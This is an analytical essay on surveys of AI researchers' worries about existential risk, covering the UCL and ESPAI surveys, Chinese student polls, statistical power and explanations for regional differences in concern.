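In 2024, respondents who worried about rogue AI were relying mostly on arguments, small experiments and films. The real incidents since then should bring existential risk to mind more easily, and may have convinced some doubters that AGI is coming. But wider belief in AGI alone would raise the share of researchers who name existential risk as their main worry to no more than 5%. For the share to reach 10%, believers would also have to name existential risk twice as often as they did in 2024.

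The share may not have risen since 2024. Events that make loss of control more vivid also draw attention to cyberattacks, unemployment and the power of a few companies, and a question that asks for one worry makes researchers choose among them. A researcher could be far more afraid of extinction than she was in 2024 and still write about unemployment because a colleague has just lost his job. It would be a mistake to quote the 3.4% as what researchers think now, or to assume that a new survey would find a much higher number.

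Surveys since 2024 haven't filled the gap because most of their questions are about other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters who answer new questions every month. In April and May 2026, for instance, they judged AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Such a panel can track how its members' expectations change, but not what they worry about most.

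No later survey appears to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers the UCL question, so there is only one measurement of their top concerns and no trend. No one has published a survey of a random sample of staff at the frontier companies with a known number of people who declined. A second round of the UCL survey could fill both gaps if it kept the same question wording and answer codes, asked respondents when they expect AGI, and recorded whether they work for a company that trains frontier models.

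## How answers differ by region

The UCL survey doesn't show whether researchers in some parts of the world name existential risk more often than researchers elsewhere. O'Donovan and colleagues tested their codes against gender, sector and three attitudes, which they expected to shape people's worries. They didn't test for differences by region, although their paper notes that controversies over new technologies can play out very differently in different societies.

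The paper's only geographical check compares researchers based in the UK with those elsewhere. The team ran it because they wanted to compare researchers from around the world with the British public, and they found no substantial divergence on major issues. This makes the comparison with the public a little safer, but it is weak evidence about existential risk, because only about 14 UK researchers would have named that risk if they did so at the average rate.

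The summary of the longer 2025 report from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation lists no regional finding either, and the first version of the report's public record has no data file from which to calculate one. The UCL paper doesn't support the claim that 3% of American or Chinese AI researchers put existential risk first.

### Where the UCL respondents worked

Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 3,765 named the country they worked in, covering 92 countries. The table applies the published shares to the 3,718 people who answered the open-ended question. It also shows how many people in each group would have named existential risk at the average rate of 3.4%. The figure for India is an estimate.

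| Place of work | Share of respondents | Approximate number of answers | Expected to name existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 29% | 1,078 | 37 |
| United States | 25% | 930 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 11% | 409 | 14 |
| China | 8% | 297 | 10 |
| India | about 3% | 125 | 4 |
| All low- and middle-income countries | 19% | 705 | 24 |

The paper reports that 17% of respondents (714 of 4,260) worked in low- and middle-income countries. The share is 19% among those who named a country. Six in ten of the 714 worked in China or India, which leaves roughly 290 people in 45 other countries, or about six per country. That is too few to draw conclusions about researchers in countries such as Kenya or Peru.

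The survey was only in English, and the team drew its sample from people who had published in English. This excluded Chinese and Japanese researchers who publish mainly in their own languages. The Chinese respondents therefore come from the most internationally connected part of Chinese AI research, and their worries may resemble those of their foreign colleagues more than those of other engineers in China.

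### What a sample this size could detect

If Chinese researchers named existential risk at exactly the average rate, about 10 of the 297 answers from China would have been about it. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for China would have run from about 1.8% to 6.1% if the team had calculated the share for each country.

A comparison of two countries has to allow for chance in both. Statisticians usually want a survey to have 80% power, which means that if a real difference of a given size exists, the survey will find it statistically significant four times out of five. The smallest difference that meets this standard is approximately

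*d* = 2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *p* is the overall share and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power.

| Groups compared | Smallest gap the survey would reliably find |
|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income countries and all others | 2.1 percentage points |
| United States and European Union | 2.3 |
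| United Kingdom and all others | 2.7 |
| China and United States | 3.4 |
| China and India | 5.4 |

For China and the United States, the gap would have to be as large as the overall share. The formula also assumes that answers vary equally in both groups. Without that assumption, if 3.4% of Americans named existential risk, the Chinese share would have to be at least about 7.5% or at most about 0.6%. That means at least 22 Chinese respondents or at most two, instead of ten. The true requirements are slightly stricter because some people who answered the open-ended question left their country blank.

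The survey could easily have missed differences even between the two largest groups. If 3% of American researchers and 4.5% of EU researchers named existential risk, those in the EU would be 50% more likely to name it, but the survey would more likely than not have missed the difference. It could also have missed a difference in the UK, where it found no divergence.

A regional table might have been interesting, but leaving it out was defensible because it could easily have led readers to mistake chance results for real differences. Five regions give ten pairs to compare, and with 51 codes that makes 510 tests. At the team's threshold of *p* < 0.05, about 25 of them would come out as significant even if researchers everywhere had identical worries.

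A survey would need about 1,300 answers from each of two countries to reliably find a two-point gap between them. Just under 4% of the people the UCL team invited answered the open-ended question, so at that rate a survey would have to invite about 35,000 researchers per country. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom about 8,000 worked in China if China's share of invitations matched its 8% share of respondents. Inviting all 165,226 authors the team had found would have raised that number to only about 13,000. A better response rate would therefore help more than a longer mailing list, and the obvious ways to try to improve it are payment, reminders and a Chinese translation.

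### How the regional mix affects the 3.4%

The overall share is an average of the regional shares, weighted by how many respondents each region supplied:

*p* = Σ *w*ᵣ × *p*ᵣ

Here *w*ᵣ is a region's share of the sample and *p*ᵣ is the share of its researchers who named existential risk. If Chinese researchers differ from everyone else and the survey included too few of them, the 3.4% is wrong for researchers worldwide, even if it is right for those who answered.

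We can estimate how wrong the overall rate might be by assuming a rate for China. If China's rate were 7%, the rate elsewhere would have to be about 3.1% to produce the 3.4% that the team found (0.08 × 7 + 0.92 × 3.1). If China then made up 30% of the sample instead of 8%, the overall rate would be about 4.3% (0.30 × 7 + 0.70 × 3.1). All the Chinese rates in the table are hypothetical, and so is the 30%, since the real proportion depends on who counts as an AI researcher.

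| Hypothetical Chinese rate | Implied rate elsewhere | Total if China is 8% of the sample | Total if China is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 7% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| 31% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 10.0% |

As the last row shows, nearly a third of researchers in China would have to name existential risk for the figure to reach 10%. About 92 of the 126 people who named it would then have worked in China, which is hard to believe because only 8% of all respondents worked there.

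The result is much the same for all low- and middle-income countries together. Raising their share of the sample from 19% to half would lift the total to 4.8% if 7% of their researchers named existential risk, and lower it to 2.5% if 1% did. Regional imbalance could move the figure by about a percentage point in either direction. Nonresponse could have distorted it more, plausibly halving or doubling it. Regions can still differ substantially without changing the total much. In the fourth row, Chinese researchers are more than twice as likely as others to name existential risk, but the world figure barely changes.

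### Where ESPAI respondents studied

ESPAI has regional results, but it groups respondents by where they studied as undergraduates, while the UCL survey groups them by where they work. Someone who took her first degree in Beijing and now works in California counts as Asian in ESPAI and as American in the UCL survey.

The table shows median answers from the 2023 round. The first row comes from the direct question about extinction or severe disempowerment. The other rows come from the question in which respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. Those medians don't add up to 100% because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person.

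| Outcome | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America | Studied elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Researchers who studied in Asia look twice as worried as the others in the first row of the table, but more hopeful in the rest. They gave more weight to both good outcomes, less to "on balance bad", and the same weight to the extremely bad outcome, for which the survey's example was human extinction.

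These answers are hard to reconcile. Anyone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction should normally give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, once they assume that very powerful machines will exist. The same tension appears across the whole ESPAI sample, where direct questions drew more high answers than the five-outcome question did. As a result, the regional gap appears when respondents are asked about extinction alone and disappears when they have to divide their probabilities among good and bad futures.

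The difference behind the first row's medians may also be small, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from one to the next. If 51% of those who studied in Asia gave at least 10%, and 46% of the others did, the medians could be 10% and 5%. The difference could also be much larger, and readers can't tell from the medians alone. Grace and colleagues give no group sizes or significance test for these regional figures. A doubled median doesn't mean that twice as many people hold the view, so it would be wrong to report that Asian researchers are twice as likely to expect extinction.

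Grace and colleagues emphasise how similar the regions are, and treat the agreement across regions, workplaces and question wordings as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. Their results support that claim, because the median is at least 5% in every region they report, but are weaker evidence that the regions agree on how large the risk is.

A regional gap in the probabilities researchers give would probably produce only a small gap in their top concerns. Suppose 60% of researchers who studied in Asia gave extinction at least a 10% chance, and 45% of the others did. Suppose also that, in both groups, one in fourteen of those who gave it that chance named existential risk as their main worry, the highest rate that fits the combined UCL and ESPAI results, and that nobody else did. Then about 4.3% of the researchers who studied in Asia and 3.2% of the others would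 name it. A survey would need nearly 5,000 answers from each group to detect that difference reliably, which is more than the UCL team received worldwide.

"Asia" puts China, India, Japan and South Korea together, and the median could hide large differences among them. Researchers who studied in Africa or Latin America fall under "elsewhere" in the five-outcome question, along with Europeans, and have no separate figure on extinction.

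### An older gap in timelines

In the ESPAI series, answers differ by region most clearly on when machines will outperform people, rather than on whether they will destroy humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, from 2016. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years.

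In 2023 the Asian group still expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else combined. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on the forecasts, so the regional difference doesn't simply reflect younger or less cited respondents.

The direction of the gap is the same in both rounds, which is a reason to believe that the difference is real, but its size is much less certain. The change from 44 years to 11 may not mean that the gap shrank, because the first figure is a comparison with North America alone and the second is a comparison with the rest of the world. The 2016 round also had only 352 respondents.

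In 2023, the group that expected powerful machines soonest also gave the highest probability to an extremely good future, so an early forecast is not a reliable sign of fear.

### Chinese students and scholars

ESPAI's Asian respondents had published at leading international venues, and many of them may have left Asia after their first degree. Surveys in China reach different people. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) summarises one by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing. It asked young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", which covers AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. According to the summary, 76% thought strong AI could be achieved, but most didn't expect it before 2050, and around 90% expected it only after 2120.

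Those dates are far later than the ESPAI forecast, in which respondents as a whole gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The definitions differ, and respondents may have taken "strong AI" to mean something closer to a conscious mind than to a machine that does every job. Still, the finding that researchers who studied in Asia expect AGI sooner may not apply to researchers in China.

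For their own survey, Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students in April 2024, 510 from Tsinghua University and 518 from Peking University. Anyone with access to the universities' internal online forums could respond, whatever they were studying. Some respondents may become AI researchers, since these are China's two most prestigious universities and both have prominent AI programmes, but the results don't show what current AI researchers think.

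The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. It also got the fewest first-place votes. Of the students, 17% agreed that AI could be a threat to the human race, 64% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

The results looked very different when the students ranked the risks of AI by how much each concerned them. Existential risk came second in first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy (26.6%). When Corvino and Li counted the full rankings, misinformation overtook existential risk, which still came third.

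Corvino and Li don't give the exact share of students who put existential risk first, but we can work out a range. Another risk came first with 26.6% of the votes, and existential risk came second. If the seven risks they name were the only options, the other six shared 73.4%, so existential risk, as the most popular of those six, had at least 12.2%. Its share was therefore between about 12% and 27%, several times the 3.4% in the UCL survey.

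That doesn't show that Chinese students worry more than the world's AI researchers. The students chose from a short list that included existential risk but left out jobs, hype and most of the other concerns that UCL respondents wrote about. The two rankings are also compatible, because a student can believe that nuclear war is more likely than AI to end humanity and still think that extinction is among the worst things AI could do. A journalist who cited only one ranking could make the same 1,028 people appear either indifferent to existential risk or preoccupied with it.

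### Comparing Chinese students with Americans

Corvino and Li conclude that elite Chinese students are less worried about existential risk from AI than people in Europe and the United States. Some of their comparisons support this. In a YouGov poll of about 1,000 American adults, 44% thought it very likely (17%) or somewhat likely (27%) that AI would cause human extinction, while 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten humanity. Between 58% and 61% of American adults supported pausing the development of large AI systems for at least six months, compared with 35% of the students.

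But American adults also ranked AI last among extinction threats when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question.

The comparison also mixes nationality with education. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites two American surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same wording. In 2023, 70% of voters agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Since a gap of about 30 points can appear within one country, the 27-point gap between elite Chinese students and American adults could come largely from comparing students with the general public.

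The difference between Harvard's 40% and the 17% from Beijing doesn't measure the effect of nationality, because the two groups of students responded to different statements. Someone can think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone and still want governments to make sure it doesn't. That person would agree with the statement the Harvard students saw but might disagree with the one the Chinese students saw.

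Corvino and Li add several warnings. They could not translate every term literally, so they used the Chinese phrase for "frontier AI" in place of "transformative AI". The survey was anonymous, but students had to supply their WeChat IDs to receive a payment of between 3 and 20 yuan, and people living under an authoritarian government may give the answers they think are acceptable. That problem is probably worst for the questions about regulation and cooperation with the United States. Pressure to rank pandemics above AI is less obvious, although the 80% of students who agreed that AI will do more good than harm were endorsing a technology that the state promotes heavily.

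### What interviewees report about other countries

In Field and colleagues' interviews about automated AI research, participants who knew the Chinese research community described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A professor from China recalled raising the subject on the social network Weibo, where people didn't think it was possible. The same professor called Chinese AI companies "very application oriented" and added, "They just want to use AI to make some money." Several European interviewees, particularly from Germany and the UK, were sceptical too, and one doctoral student contrasted this with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

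Field and colleagues rightly call these international comparisons speculative. There were only 25 interviews, and some of the remarks about China describe what an interviewee thinks other people believe. Weibo users are not a sample of AI researchers. Someone can also doubt an intelligence explosion without dismissing existential risk, which has other possible causes.

Still, the remarks fit the Beijing survey's late dates better than ESPAI's early ones. The two surveys may differ because Chinese researchers who publish at the leading international conferences, many of whom may work abroad, think differently from their colleagues at home. Testing this guess would require asking both groups the same question.

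### Data that could narrow the gap

Of the 272 specialists on the panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled, 79% came from Europe or North America, leaving about 57 from the rest of the world. The main text of their study doesn't compare regions, and a comparison wouldn't reveal much. If a fifth of the panel put a risk among their top three concerns, the two groups would have to differ by about 17 percentage points for the study to detect the difference reliably. The severity ratings come from even fewer people, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. One risk had just 34 raters, of whom perhaps seven would be from outside Europe and North America. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so others can compare regions, but the margins of error would be wide.

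ESPAI is more promising because *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the full set of anonymised responses. If the file still records where people studied, anyone could calculate the share in each region who gave at least 10%, with the number of people behind it and a confidence interval. These figures would be more useful than the two regional medians. A short analysis could show whether the doubled median for Asia reflects respondents choosing from a few round numbers or a real difference of opinion.

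AI Impacts has since published the results of the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The announcement gives no regional figures, but a second set of answers to the extinction question, split by region as in 2023, would show whether the Asian median is still higher.

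## What could explain the regional differences

In ESPAI, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave extinction twice the median probability that those who studied in North America or Europe did, but they also gave more weight to an extremely good future. Neither greater fear nor greater optimism about AI among Asian researchers can alone explain both results. The Beijing student survey and the interviewees' remarks about China suggest less worry, so there may be several regional differences with separate causes.

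Six explanations seem worth taking seriously. More than one could be true, and nobody has yet run a survey that could separate them.

### Where the idea grew

Most of the people who work on AI safety live in the United States and Britain, with smaller numbers in Canada and the rest of Europe. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, describes a community whose members move between jobs, fellowships and shared houses from San Francisco to London. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe how online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold the community together. Researchers in a city like Bangalore can read the forums but are much less likely to share a house with someone who writes on them.

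If the regional differences come from differences in exposure to the arguments, researchers who know the arguments equally well should be about equally worried, wherever they come from. The link Field found between familiarity and worry makes this explanation plausible, although it doesn't show which causes which.

Ideas about AI risk have spread between regions. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain and improve itself. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper that classifies the dangers of AGI in roughly the same way as earlier Western work. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a 45-degree line on a graph. He introduced the idea soon after METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, published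 a similar graph.

The essay describes some of this work as muddled and suggests that it may not have faced much hostile debate. One reader commented that a map of scientific papers showed only eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese papers made up more than a tenth. Most were about subjects such as explaining a model's outputs or making it robust to attack. The comment doesn't give the total number of clusters, so it's hard to tell what share these eight represent.

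ESPAI counts against the simple version of the exposure explanation, because people who studied in Asia gave a probability twice as high as people who studied in North America, closest to the centre of the debate. Many of the Asian group may have since moved to California and heard the same arguments as their colleagues, but that would lead them to give similar answers. Anyone with the survey's raw responses could test the explanation by comparing people from the two regions who had given the subject the same amount of thought. If the gap stayed the same, exposure would not be the cause.

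### Language and translation

The usual Chinese term for existential risk is *shengcun fengxian*, literally "survival risk". Gittings (2025) finds in *Existential Risk* that the term appears mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research. In the 2024 issues of six leading Chinese foreign affairs journals, he found only a few articles that dealt, even to a limited extent, with a crisis facing the whole world.

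Searching for the term *shengcun fengxian* can miss relevant statements, though. The official English version of a 2023 Chinese government document calls the survival of human civilisation "an existential issue that must be squarely faced". The word translated as "existential" is *xianshi*, which means only "actual" or "realistic". The search would therefore miss this passage, even though it is one of the bleakest official statements on the subject.

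Answers that mention consciousness are harder to code. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". To many English-speaking researchers, that sounds like a claim about inner experience. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that Zhang probably means a system with long-term goals, an understanding of its own situation and the ability to plan, which is close to what Western researchers fear.

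A coder could easily have put the UCL survey answer "AI becoming conscious" under advanced AI rather than existential risk. Only about 10 answers about existential risk would be expected from China, so putting four of them in another category would have cut the Chinese share from 3.4% to 2.0%, even if people's fears did not differ.

The translation of "existential risk" can affect surveys in Chinese, but not the UCL survey or ESPAI, because neither used the term in its question. ESPAI described the outcome instead. The UCL survey's English-only rule could matter more, by leaving out researchers who work mainly in their own languages. If those researchers follow the English-language debate less and worry less, surveys of internationally active researchers overstate the worry in their home countries. This would help reconcile ESPAI's results with the Beijing students' answers, but it wouldn't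 explain the extra weight on very good outcomes unless international careers also attract people who are enthusiastic about AI.

A survey team could easily test the effect of wording by randomly giving bilingual researchers either an English or a Chinese questionnaire. If the two groups' answers matched, the choice of language would not be distorting them, and the only remaining question would be whom the survey leaves out.

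### Politics and speech in China

The Chinese state promotes AI heavily, and researchers there may hesitate to sound pessimistic about it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* warns that shrewd people generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines, and that prominent figures sometimes repeat messages they are told to deliver. It adds that experts have considerable leeway where the leadership has not settled on a view.

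Researchers probably had that leeway when they answered these surveys. ESPAI went out in October 2023, the students answered in April 2024 and the UCL team's fieldwork ended that July. China's internet regulator first described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Respondents had no detailed official position on the subject to contradict, or to repeat instead of giving their own view.

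Chinese scientists and officials have since made many public statements. The last row of the table comes from *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post on Chinese reactions to the debate. The other rows come from the essay and The Straits Times.

| Date | Who | What they said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Huang Tiejun | Hoped for a benign superbrain, but wrote that "angels or devils remains to be seen" |
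| 2022 | Zhang Bo | Argued that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary |
| 2023 | Huang Tiejun | Signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Could not rule out that AI would copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | The same regulator | Added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario, and a principle of preventing loss of control |
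| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Said that AI should "always remain under human control" |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | Warned that AI might form aims people never intended and put humanity's survival at risk |

According to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk than the *Qiushi* essay. jacquesthibs points out that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand its phrase for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "intelligence burst".

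Ordinary readers in China can also find gloomy writing about AI. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a report by the newspaper Global Times about three Anthropic researchers who fear that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese business site's essay about a future of deep disempowerment, compares humanity's position to that of Native Americans after the European conquest. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (ifeng, 2026), an article about a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, says that humans may well be losing their understanding and control of AI.

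All three pieces report warnings from Americans, which fits the explanation based on where the idea developed better than the one based on censorship. But they don't prove that speech is free. A story about American companies frightened by their own products may suit Beijing, whose state security minister has warned that advanced American models endanger Chinese infrastructure. Printing such a story is less risky than writing that a Chinese laboratory is about to lose control of its model.

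The riskiest opinion to express may be that China should slow down. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026 and described a Chinese lead as a grave danger, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering", TechRadar reported. Huang's position has shifted in a similar direction. He gave no sign of regretting signing the pause letter, but he said in a 2025 interview that one shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the answer was to build stronger shields.

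Chinese researchers may also sincerely hold different expectations about AI. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If so, their staff can be enthusiastic about AGI without accepting a premise behind much of the argument that AI could cause extinction. The scepticism about self-improving AI that interviewees described in 2025 may already be fading. Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

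Researchers who are afraid to speak out would likely give low probabilities of extinction and express high hopes for AI. ESPAI's Asian group expressed high hopes but did not give low probabilities. This doesn't rule out fear as an explanation, because the group includes people who may not share it, such as those who studied in India, Japan and South Korea, and Chinese researchers who now live abroad.

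A list experiment would be a better test. Half the respondents see four harmless statements about AI and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus "AI could end human civilisation". If the first half agree with 2.0 statements on average and the other half with 2.2, about 20% must agree with the extra statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer.

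This protection costs a lot of precision. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. That would be enough to discover that the 17% of Beijing students who called AI a threat to humanity were really 40%. It would be useless for a top concern that 3% of people name. If anonymity made no difference in a large enough experiment, the political explanation would be in trouble.

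### Present harms and unequal benefits

Some researchers from poorer countries object that a debate about extinction neglects more immediate questions of ownership and exclusion. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western technology companies hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on imported software and infrastructure. On this view, the first questions about an AI system are who controls it and whether it works for the people it is used on. Sadhana Sanjay raised a related concern at the Indian webinar on the UCL survey, where she said she wanted to broaden the category "AI researcher".

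Where researchers come from is a poor guide to which side of this argument they take. Birhane works in Dublin, so she would count as a researcher in the European Union in the UCL survey, and many American and European specialists in AI ethics share her view. Some researchers in Africa work on catastrophic risk, including at the ILINA Program in Nairobi, founded by the Kenyan legal scholar Cecil Abungu.

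If the explanation is right, UCL answers from researchers in low- and middle-income countries should mention inequality, concentrated power and foreign companies more often, and extinction less often. The UCL team already has about 705 answers from these countries with which to check the first difference. If it merged its codes for power, inequality, profit motives and technology companies, which cover at most 13% of all answers, it could reliably detect a gap of about four percentage points. A smaller gap or none would count against the explanation, at least as a large effect. However, six in ten of these researchers work in China or India, so the result would be weak evidence about Africa or Latin America.

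Surveys of the public give mixed support to the idea that people with less of a safety net have more to fear from AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) covers 29 countries where interviewers asked adults how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many jobs within ten years. About 82% were worried in the Philippines and 43% in Finland, which fits the idea. But in a 37-country survey by the Pew Research Center, people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income ones to expect job losses (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). Americans were the third most pessimistic, with 71% expecting fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026).

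How much people worry about job losses can depend on more than how likely they think those losses are. A Finn who expects AI to replace many workers may trust the state to look after those workers, while a Filipino call centre worker may be frightened by a much smaller chance of job losses.

The argument about present harms is also about priorities, so it doesn't bear directly on ESPAI's probabilities. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still spend her career working on discrimination. We might expect people who think the benefits will go to foreign companies to give a lower probability to an extremely good future for humanity, but the Asian group gave a higher one. However, ESPAI has no separate figures for Africa or Latin America, where this explanation would be most likely to apply.

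### Optimism about technology

People in many Asian countries are more relaxed about AI than Americans are, and researchers may share the attitudes of the public around them. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

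The pattern seems to have lasted. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026), which reports on Pew's 37-country survey, describes concern as "especially widespread in high-income countries". According to the survey firm SSRS, 52% of American adults were mainly concerned about AI in June 2026 and 9% were mainly excited.

Gallup's results are much more positive. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives.

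The question wording probably explains part of the contrast. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and many do. No more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any country in its 2025 survey. Gallup also finds high worry in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*), so the two pollsters agree more about which publics are anxious than about how anxious people are overall.

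None of this shows that researchers' views follow those of their compatriots. The UCL respondents were far more positive about AI than the British public. Differences between countries' researchers could still reflect national attitudes, since Korean researchers might be more hopeful than British ones by as much as the Korean public is more hopeful than the British public.

The UCL team found no substantial difference between researchers in the UK and elsewhere. We might have expected one if UK researchers had come to share the British public's worry about AI. But about six in ten of the researchers elsewhere worked in the EU or the United States, where many people are worried too. Comparing researchers in South Korea and the United States, where public opinion is very different, would be a much stronger test. If those researchers gave the same answers, national optimism would not be a good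 explanation.

Optimism fits most of the Asian group's answers in ESPAI, but optimists should not have doubled the probability of extinction.

Perhaps these researchers expect AI to have bigger effects of every kind, which would fit their earlier forecast for when machines will outperform people. Huang, for example, has called AGI a "guardian" of human civilisation and also signed a letter to pause its development. I find this more convincing than plain optimism, but someone who expects bigger effects should also give more weight to an extremely bad outcome, which the Asian group did not.

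### Artefacts of who answered and how

The regional gap could also come from differences between respondents other than region. Grace and colleagues published median answers for several other groups, which allows a rough check.

| Group in ESPAI 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Extremely good | On balance good | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia | 10% | 15% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
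| Studied in North America | 5% | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Had thought more about the subject | 9% | 15% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Had thought less about it | 5% | 10% | 30% | 12% | 5% |
| Works in industry | 5% | 12.75% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Works in academia | 5% | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% |

Respondents who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave almost the same answers on extinction and on both extreme outcomes as those who had studied in Asia. Both groups gave higher probabilities to extinction and to a very good future, but not to a very bad one. If respondents who studied in Asia had also thought more about the subject, that might explain most of the puzzling part of the regional pattern.

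The match does not hold for the milder outcomes. Those who had thought more were less inclined than the rest to expect a moderately good future and more inclined to expect a moderately bad one, while the Asian group leaned the other way on both. The published figures also contain a mistake. Another table in the same paper shows that 68% of those who had thought less gave an extremely good outcome a probability above 10%, but their median was 10%, so at most half of them can have done so. Someone would have to check the raw responses before relying on the match.

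If more of the Asian group worked in industry, that could explain some of its optimism, but not its answer on extinction, where industry and academia had the same median. Career stage seems unlikely to explain much, since it made little difference to respondents' forecasts. Grace and colleagues don't compare research areas. If Asian universities send more of their graduates into one branch of AI, and people in that branch worry more, a difference between branches would look like a difference between regions.

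Regional differences in how people use numbers are harder to rule out. Respondents who were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything gave a combined answer of 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability of this happening by fixed years, and their combined answer was 34 years away. Changing the question format can therefore double an answer, a difference as large as the regional gap on extinction.

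One possible explanation is that people who studied in Asia tend to write 10% where others write 5% to mean "unlikely". They should then give higher answers about every unlikely event, but they didn't for the extremely bad outcome. However, respondents had to make those five probabilities add up to 100%, which may have limited the effect. A future survey could test this by asking everyone to estimate a known probability, such as the chance of dying in a road accident this year. If the Asian group's estimates were also twice as high as everyone else's, the gap on extinction would reflect how people use numbers rather than what they believe about AI.

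ESPAI defines region by where respondents took their first degree, which may create the most serious artefact in the regional comparison. People who move abroad to work on AI may well expect more from it, both good and bad, than classmates who stayed. Suppose half of those who studied in Asia now work elsewhere, and 58% of those who left give extinction at least a 10% chance, compared with 44% of those who stayed. The share for the whole group would then be 51%, so its median would be at least 10%, while the median among those working in Asia would be below 10%. Asking for both place of study and place of work would settle this and add only one question.

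### Differences within Asia and the West

Even with better data, "Asia" would be a poor unit of comparison, because an average would hide the differences between its countries. In the surveys that Bautista and colleagues analyse, people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than most with driverless cars and with operations performed by robots. The Philippines had the highest level of concern about both, and about jobs.

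Western publics also differ too much to be treated as one group. Americans worried more than average about jobs (68%) but were close to the average on robot surgery, and Finns were among the least worried about jobs. Wealth doesn't consistently explain the differences either. South Korea is rich and has one of the least concerned publics, while Brazil, which is much poorer, was among the most concerned in 2025.

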